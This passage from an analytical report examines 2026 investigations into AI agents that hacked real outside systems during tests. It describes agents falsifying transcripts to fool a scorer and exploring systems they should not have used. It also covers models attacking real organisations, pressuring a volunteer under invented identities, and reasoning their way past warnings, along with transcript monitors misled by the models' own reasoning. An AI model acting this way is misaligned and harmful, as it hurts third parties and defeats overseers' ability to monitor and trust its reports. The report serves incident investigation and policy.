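The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long, a token being a word or part of one. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 250 hours to read a transcript of 5 million tokens, and more than 150 years of full-time work to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents.

These analysis agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They searched the transcripts, often by directing large groups of other agents, and selected a small number of passages for the investigators to read. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and did not always put the important findings first. The investigators checked samples by hand, but short passages mean little without the surrounding pages, so they largely had to trust the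 analysis agents.

Some of that trust was misplaced. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes.

More troublingly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour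 was, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

This looks like contextual bias, which misled the fingerprint examiners in the Mayfield case. A transcript contains the agent's justification next to each action, and the analysis agent read both together. The second opinion was also a much weaker check than it seemed, because it came from the same model and repeated the same error. PCAST made a similar point when it objected to multiplying fingerprint examiners' error rates.

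A partial remedy, borrowed from sequential unmasking, would be to have an analysis agent describe the actions before it sees the reasoning. METR got somewhat better results by changing the instructions it gave its analysis agents. Using another company's model would also have helped, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the analysis, had taken part in the attack and might have been inclined to protect other agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its work but said they were not confident they would have caught any. OpenAI might well have refused to send confidential transcripts to a competitor's servers, but a model with downloadable weights could have run on OpenAI's own machines.

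METR believes nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available, and says its AI analysis agents helped it understand the incident dramatically faster. It also says it is less confident in these findings than in those from simpler incidents that people can investigate themselves.

### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI's investigators had access to everything the outsiders lacked. They reviewed millions of old runs and concluded that training had encouraged the behaviour. For instance, one agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found the original and copied it, and training rewarded it for doing so. This kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model, as did exploring systems the agents should not have been using.

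OpenAI also found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which is good evidence that hard or impossible tasks led agents to the board. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to join the board.

These are the only detailed findings on the root cause, and no outsider has tested them. Nor has any outsider tested OpenAI's claim that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI says it used hindsight to improve its searches of old runs. If it tuned the monitoring the same way, the fact that the monitoring would have caught this incident is weak evidence that it will catch the next one.

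The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI presents the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators made the same point to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that some agents did look for solutions to particular tasks, so OpenAI's version has some basis. METR's is more convincing, because most of the messages before the attack concerned ways of deceiving the scorer. The motive matters for prevention, because hiding the answers more carefully wouldn't stop an agent that already has them and wants to falsify the record.

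OpenAI was also the only party to examine its own conduct. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the tests, and the team on call advised that there was no need to stop them. On 5 July, after a system failure, staff found that agents had taken over one of the company's internal systems. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood how significant the messages were, and that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An outside investigator should ask the managers involved why the tests resumed so quickly, but the agreement excluded that question.

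CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, had a more limited role. OpenAI hired it to assist OpenAI's lawyers and says it helped validate key findings and suggest improvements. OpenAI does not list the findings CrowdStrike checked, so readers can't tell whether the validation covered only the technical timeline or also the explanation in terms of training. A company in this position can help catch factual mistakes, but it is accountable to its client.

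Forlini also noticed that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. OpenAI did not respond when Forlini asked about this. METR described the instructions only in general terms, saying that the agents were to use one intended weakness in each program and would fail if they used another route.

### How independent was it?

Critics called the team far too small and the questions far too narrow. They objected to the dates covered, the lack of access to the main model and the use of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge AI agents. Some argued that METR should have withdrawn when it realised the agents' cooperation had begun before the period it was allowed to study. Others thought no investigation was independent if the company could cut the text and decide whether to invite the investigators back. They wanted a law giving investigators the kind of access that the US government's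 air accident investigators have.

The investigators reply that OpenAI gave them more time and data when they asked. The visits grew from two days to six and the transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300, and OpenAI let them process ten times as much text per minute as at first. METR says the broader data greatly strengthened the report, and calls the exercise an excellent precedent. This answers the complaint about data fairly well, but not the complaint about scope, since the final report covers the same seven questions.

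The technology newsletter Platformer drew attention to an incident that the investigators could not examine. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI discusses this only briefly. An AI company's agents taking over part of its own systems is arguably more alarming than the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim passages from the agents' chain of thought. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100, and they paraphrased the rest. OpenAI also cut some details of how it had trained and used the research model. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention, and they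 wrote that it had not. This safeguard is useful because readers would at least have known if something important was missing.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its emphasis and tone. They acknowledged in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. They also published findings unfavorable to OpenAI, such as the falsified transcripts, so the report was not a whitewash. But METR felt pressure without being given an order, which is how independence usually fails in forensic laboratories. OpenAI did not pay the investigators a fee, but it chose them, set the limits of their inquiry and had a say in what they published.

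METR had no legal right of entry, so if it had refused such terms, it probably would have seen nothing, and the public would have had only OpenAI's account of why the agents acted as they did.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

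OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) also reported the researchers' side. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

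The two accounts could both be true. Korbak's job may have included talking to METR, and he may still have told METR something that a company policy covered. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair unless OpenAI says what the researchers shared, and it may have legitimate reasons not to. METR's August report doesn't depend on whether the dismissals were fair, since most of its evidence came from transcripts and messages.

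The effect on future investigations is easier to foresee, because the researchers wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company. They addressed the letter to recipients including the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Both are part of the governance process that reviewed the company's response to the incident.

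METR's investigators had no power to make anyone answer questions and relied on researchers who were willing to talk. They described the people they met as forthcoming. Whether or not the three dismissed employees broke a rule, staff who saw them lose their jobs over contact with an outside organisation will probably be more guarded with the next investigators, at least until OpenAI says what staff may share.

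## Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute investigating their own tests

When OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded by searching its own test records for similar incidents. It found three and announced them on 30 July 2026. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the British government's science department, reported that models had targeted outsiders during one of its own tests. Each organisation then investigated incidents that its own decisions had helped to cause. Both did much more than read transcripts, and Anthropic withdrew its first explanation because of what this further work revealed.

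### Anthropic's first account

The three cases occurred in *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of data, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it had access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found the incidents the next day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

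Claude Opus 4.7 had the most serious impact. In four runs it broke into the systems of a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and it reached several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public code registry. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation, then identified it as real and stopped.

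Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and alignment is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic argued that the instructions had led the models, "arguably reasonably", to believe that everything they encountered was part of the exercise.

The same account contained evidence against this view. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then argued its way to the conclusion that the internet was simulated. Anthropic reported both facts but still treated the models' statements as a guide to what they believed.

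### The September revision

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both alignment problems, to the operational failure. On 9 September Anthropic published a much longer assessment and withdrew its July interpretation. It wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when the only evidence was what Claude had written. It said it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents. The FBI's hair examiners also claimed more than their evidence supported, but they did so for decades, whereas Anthropic corrected itself in six weeks.

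Anthropic also reported a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times and eventually broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for an upcoming outside review by METR.

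Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity. Its breadth is reassuring, but finding four incidents its designers already knew about doesn't show that it would find unknown ones. Anthropic could measure how well the search finds incidents by planting altered transcripts among the real ones, as Houston does with fake cases.

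Anthropic also tested one of its monitors, a Claude model that reads transcripts afterward, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the written reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. If the model that reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts also read the chain of thought, it could have missed other incidents for the same reason. The result also supports reading the actions before the reasoning.

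### Rerunning a model from an edited transcript

Most of the new evidence came from a method called *resampling*. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, change something in it and let the model continue from there many times. In longer reruns, another Claude model simulates the computer's responses, so the actions have no real effect. A separate model then classifies what the rerun model did. An investigator could resample the clinic's agent from just before the deletion, restore the warning that the scaffolding had cut off, and see whether the agent still deletes the bookings.

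| Model | Change to the transcript | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the network was real | Reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of unauthorised actions stayed at about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet | The model never published the software by the original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated one |
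| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was an established business | Contact with the real company hardly changed (69% to 67%) |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Contact fell to 23%, nearly all of it reading only |
| Opus 4.7 | An explicit prohibition in the user's turn | Contact fell to zero |
| Internal model | An invented name in place of the real company's | Stopping fell from 5.5% to zero |

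The two released models therefore had different problems. Opus 4.7 recognised the company as real and assumed it had permission, so a clear notice mostly stopped it. Mythos 5 continued even when it acknowledged in its reasoning that the target might be real, and only an unambiguous statement stopped it from following its original plan. Reading the transcripts alone had not distinguished these explanations.

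Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 which systems it could touch. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, 55% when one turn came in between, and 40% when three did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. The result suggests that a warning early in a long task gives weak protection.

The reruns also undid the most encouraging finding from July, when Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because its newest model, the internal one, had stopped by itself. When researchers restarted that model at the point where it had recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every stretch of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't,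 the model could have continued for much longer. The original run was one sample of the model's possible behaviour, and investigators of a single incident usually have only one sample.

Rerunning an edited transcript never reproduces the original conditions exactly, and the transcript still contains the model's earlier misbehaviour, which the model may simply continue. Editing can also change the model's behaviour by itself. When researchers inserted a neutral sentence into the internal model's reasoning, the rate of stopping rose from 5.5% to 14%. A sentence saying that the target was real raised it to 100%, which is far too large a change for editing alone to explain, but editing alone could explain a small difference between two versions of a transcript.

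### Questions, context and the model's internals

Anthropic's researchers also cut off the incident transcripts at different points, added a question from a human and collected many answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 of 1,881, this had fallen to about 15%. When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It took back the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

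The models' answers depended on how the questions were worded. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% versus 13%) when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had authority to enter the real company's system, but when asked who had granted the authority and whether it covered a real company, it always conceded that it had none. The follow-up strongly hints at the right answer, so this concession is no more reliable than a suspect's agreement with a leading question.

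Another experiment tested whether context had influenced how Mythos 5 interpreted its evidence. Researchers showed the computer's outputs from the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, while the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly treated only 1% that way. The design resembles Dror and Hampikian's test of DNA analysts who did not know the case. But the copies were asked whether each output was real or simulated, and the original run was not, which explains some of the gap. The internal model's results allow a fairer comparison because that model had reasoned at length about whether its internet was real. It read 31% of the evidence as real in context, compared with 66% for separate copies.

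Finally, Anthropic examined the models' internal activity with two tools. *Natural language autoencoders* turn this activity into a written description, and the *template lens* measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. Mythos 5 had referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions. In 44 of them (19%), the autoencoders' descriptions presented the environment as real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. The template lens showed signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text.

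Anthropic calls these results weakly suggestive. The first tool's output is sometimes made up, and the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool would describe a simulated test as real. The error in the July account was to take a model's words for its beliefs, and an investigator could make the same error with the output of these tools.

Of its four kinds of evidence, Anthropic trusts the model's chain of thought and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. But both rely on the model's own account, and PCAST held that experience can't replace a measured error rate. AI graders also sorted most of the outputs, and Anthropic's staff could not check them all. Nobody has measured how often any of the four methods finds the true cause of a model's behaviour. Anthropic could start by giving examiners transcripts from a version of Claude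 Opus 4.8 that it deliberately trained to cheat on tests, and seeing whether they identify the cause without being told about the training.

### A decision made in training

One finding would have been difficult for an outsider to reach. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible, and another without those exercises but with a penalty for unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen before. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release.

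Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of them averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic found no single cause of the behaviour, and the rate of milder biased reasoning did not rise during training. Few outside investigators would have known to ask about a version that the company had discarded, which is a strong argument for including a developer's own staff in an investigation. This approach depends on the developer choosing to disclose something embarrassing, as Anthropic did.

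### The institute's incident

On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring at UK AISI detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source software project. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. UK AISI published its *Incident Report* on 4 August.

The institute had been comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. It ran seven models 122 times, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Staff counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, spread over 9 of its 43 runs, and one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced the other two. Most of the 19 were part of a single effort in which an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting its malicious change,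 which the volunteer refused to do. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were careful.

The institute's findings were worse in some respects than Anthropic's. Anthropic emphasised in September that Claude had never tried to hide its actions or coordinate with other agents in the four incidents in its own tests. In the institute's test, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it, and one left public messages that later agents found and used. Mythos 5 was responsible for nearly all of the unsanctioned actions and had also caused Anthropic's most worrying incident.

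UK AISI listed its own mistakes. It had deliberately opened internet access so that agents could download tools, and had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. It had not monitored the test as it ran, and its instructions had not forbidden the agents from using the internet against outsiders. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means, though agents also broke the rules in some correctly configured runs. Unlike Anthropic in July, the institute declined to say what the agent had believed, writing that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

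Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported Anthropic's first response, which was that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about safe testing. By then the UK AI Security Institute had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

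The August report is the institute's main account of decisions its own staff made. An outside investigator would ask who was responsible for reviewing internet access as models improved, and why nobody caught the faulty prompts beforehand. Colorado, by contrast, brought in another state's investigators for the Woods inquiry.

### What the institute learned by October

The institute published its analysis of the model on 23 October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers also used reruns, but with a different kind of edit. When a transcript becomes too long for a model to read at once, the software replaces it with a summary, a step called *compaction*. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the volunteer was a real person with no part in the test. They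 then either let the model continue, with simulated replies, or asked it whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that it would be. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every rerun, even after all 16 edits. They then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns, and with so few reruns the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that an operator would normally put such an instruction in the prompt. In one of the three cases, the model also wrote in its reasoning that the summary contradicted itself. Even so, the difference between what a model says when questioned and what it does during a long task is a serious problem for anyone who tests a model's judgment by interviewing it.

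Six of the seven models in this experiment showed the gap. It narrowed when the question was just whether the volunteer was real, and only three models, all from Anthropic, then showed it clearly.

The researchers also compiled 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for AI assistants that the volunteer was an AI agent, though a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than any other model, and all the errors favoured the conclusion that the volunteer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of motivated reasoning. However, they knew the volunteer was real when they decided which arguments were invalid. The result could have been stronger if a panel that did not know this had judged the arguments in both directions.

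Both organisations then tested whether the behaviour was common, using simulated exercises and versions of the same automated tool, Petri, in which one model plays the environment for another. Their results for the newer models are very different:

| Model | Institute: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: took any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
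| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Anthropic counted more kinds of behaviour, including faking an identity, and its tool tried to provoke the model. Mythos 5 did worst of these models in both tests. The two tests differ so much on the size of the improvement since then that neither set of percentages is a reliable estimate of the rate in real use.

Part of the improvement may also come from models recognising the test. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the institute's runs, while newer Anthropic models mentioned this much more often. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the computer's replies were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or better at noticing tests.

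### Who checked the findings

| | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| How it found the incidents | Search of old runs after OpenAI's disclosure | Security alert while runs were under way |
| Time from discovery to first public account | 6 days | 7 days |
| First explanation | Mainly an operational failure | Several causes, with the agent's understanding uncertain |
| Detailed analysis of the models | 9 September | 23 October |
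| Outside reviewer | METR | METR |

Anthropic published its transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so any researcher can dispute the company's interpretation. The institute gave Anthropic access to its transcripts, which a few researchers at each organisation saw in full and a larger group saw in redacted form. Anthropic published its results in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day that the institute published its own. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the behaviour that Anthropic assessed as severe overreach and dishonesty.

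The two analyses broadly agree, and a company's agreement with criticism of its own model carries weight. But the teams discussed their findings with each other as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be. The institute also relies on developers for access to models with the safety filters off, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It had no information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, so it could only explain the cause indirectly.

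METR's terms with Anthropic are much better than those it had at OpenAI. Anthropic promised access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. In July, Anthropic had also mentioned letting METR run the relevant models, which OpenAI could not offer for its deactivated research model. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but METR cannot enforce this. Anthropic's summary of the terms does not mention who may redact the report or delay it.

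The institute said in August that it was still settling the scope of METR's review. In October it was sharing the transcripts and "relevant access" with METR, whose review was still to come. Anthropic's eight weeks would have ended in early November if they began when it announced the agreement. Until METR publishes, the only detailed analyses of either set of incidents come from Anthropic and the institute.

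METR's past reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments give some idea of what to expect. In October 2025 METR judged that Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage risk were justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version, which it could do because it had seen the evidence behind them. In May 2026 METR published two versions of its review of another Anthropic report, on the risks of automated AI research. The updated version took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make, and METR added an appendix explaining the differences. If METR does the same for the incidents, readers will be able to see how far comments from Anthropic or the institute altered its findings.

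## Which public bodies can investigate AI incidents

METR investigated OpenAI's agents because OpenAI gave it access. Governments have since begun to demand reports of AI incidents, and a few authorities can force a company to hand over evidence. But the European Union, the United States and Australia still have no public body to carry out *safety investigations* of AI incidents, which look for causes to prevent a repeat and leave blame and punishment to others. Without such a body, what the public learns about an incident depends on which companies have to report, which authorities can compel evidence and whether anyone has to publish the findings.

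### Reporting laws in Europe and two American states

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the company establishes that its model was probably involved. This gives more time to a company that monitors its agents poorly. OpenAI's staff noticed agents misbehaving from May but did not connect them with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July.

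Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents from these developers, examine their models itself or through experts it appoints, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are meant for checking whether a company has obeyed the Act. OpenAI notified EU authorities about Hugging Face, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance research organisation. But EU rules did not require an independent investigation, and they do not require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

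The Act may also have a gap, because it exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. The Commission interprets the duties for the most capable models as starting when training starts, which would cover such a model, but no court has ruled on that interpretation.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond. GovAI reports that state officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold.

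The reason is the definition, which covers four kinds of event. Three of them require that somebody has died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has already caused harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The break-in caused none of these harms. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents had falsified transcripts to fool a scorer, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. However, the deception must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the company is the first to judge whether it does. If the company decides that the risk is not high enough, the state may never hear of the incident.

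The emergency office must publish an anonymous summary of the reports each year, starting in 2027, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027, so it did not apply in July. It shortens the deadline to 72 hours and gives oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

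All these laws concentrate on the largest developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) respond to New York's law by arguing for independent reporting on a much wider range of systems. They cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They also note that people had downloaded huge numbers of agent tools by early 2026, and that half the downloaded agents were meant to work in unconstrained environments. The company that supplied the clinic's booking agent would probably not have to report under California's law, because it only runs someone else's model.

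### The White House demand

In early October, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications on the department's real website, after the practice copy of the form it was supposed to fill in failed to load. All the applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported that the White House had responded by telling AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. The order came from a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

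The task force called disclosure a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the demand as a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over AI companies. Companies may comply for a while anyway, because they have other reasons to avoid a fight with the White House. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But a company that stays silent has not clearly broken any law, and nothing obliges the government to investigate or publish what it receives.

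The task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Hoefer also describes a case that shows how hard it will be to set a deadline. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a crime to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and they complained of a delay of about two months. Anthropic would count as fairly prompt if the deadline ran from detection, but would be penalized for missing the tip if it ran from the event. Counting from the event would give companies a reason to improve their monitoring, but it would also make some of them late before they knew anything had happened.

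Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, writes that in November the task force discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks against them. The US law that supports the sharing of cyber threat information was due to expire a month later.

### The October guidance

A day after the task force's first formal meeting, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks.

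NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as a case in which an agent breaks through its operator's limits by doing something significant and "uninstructed". The definition applies even if the agent harms nobody outside the company. The Hugging Face break-in clearly qualifies, as does the later takeover of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. METR's investigators could not examine that takeover. The agencies separately define a "near-miss" as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

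Several of the practices address failures from the summer of 2026. Companies should restrict communication between agents to intended channels, which OpenAI failed to do, and should tell agents clearly what is out of bounds, which the UK AI Security Institute failed to do in its own test. They should also preserve evidence, which Hoefer notes includes keeping tamper-resistant logs. OpenAI's agents had been able to falsify entries in their transcripts.

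The definition counts an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so an agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page has not caused a control incident. This is a sensible way to sort finished cases, but it will be awkward to apply at the start, when a company often can't tell whether an attacker was involved. If the clinic's agent deletes the bookings, whether that counts as a control incident depends on what an investigation finds, and the company may use the uncertainty to delay reporting. It would be safer for companies to report incidents before classifying them.

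This work is at an early stage. More than 400 people attended NIST's workshop in May, but *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin NIST published in November, still lists evidence collection and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as future work.

### Subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission

Unlike the task force, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can already issue legal demands for documents and testimony and ask a federal court to enforce them. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

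These demands might produce better evidence than METR had, but the FTC will use it to determine whether the companies misled or harmed consumers, because its usual authority covers unfair or deceptive business practices. It does not need to know why training encouraged agents to cheat. It also keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case, and most companies settle. The public may learn nothing if the FTC closes its inquiry without action.

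### Australia's response

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a web portal linked to Australia's public healthcare system. OpenAI did not disclose this until September. In October a parliamentary committee wrote to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents and safety findings, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting. Experts inside a company could see problems long before an outside investigator does, but they might become less independent as they get to know the people they report on. The US nuclear regulator faces the same risk with its resident inspectors and moves them to another plant after some years.

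The prime minister's department carried out its own inquiry. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It also criticised the government. Officials had tested their procedures for malicious hackers, and they did not consider this incident's wider implications early on because they were unsure whether it was something new. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines.

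Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself creates no duty to report and sets no start date. Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans an AI safety regulator and a requirement that AI companies report hacks.

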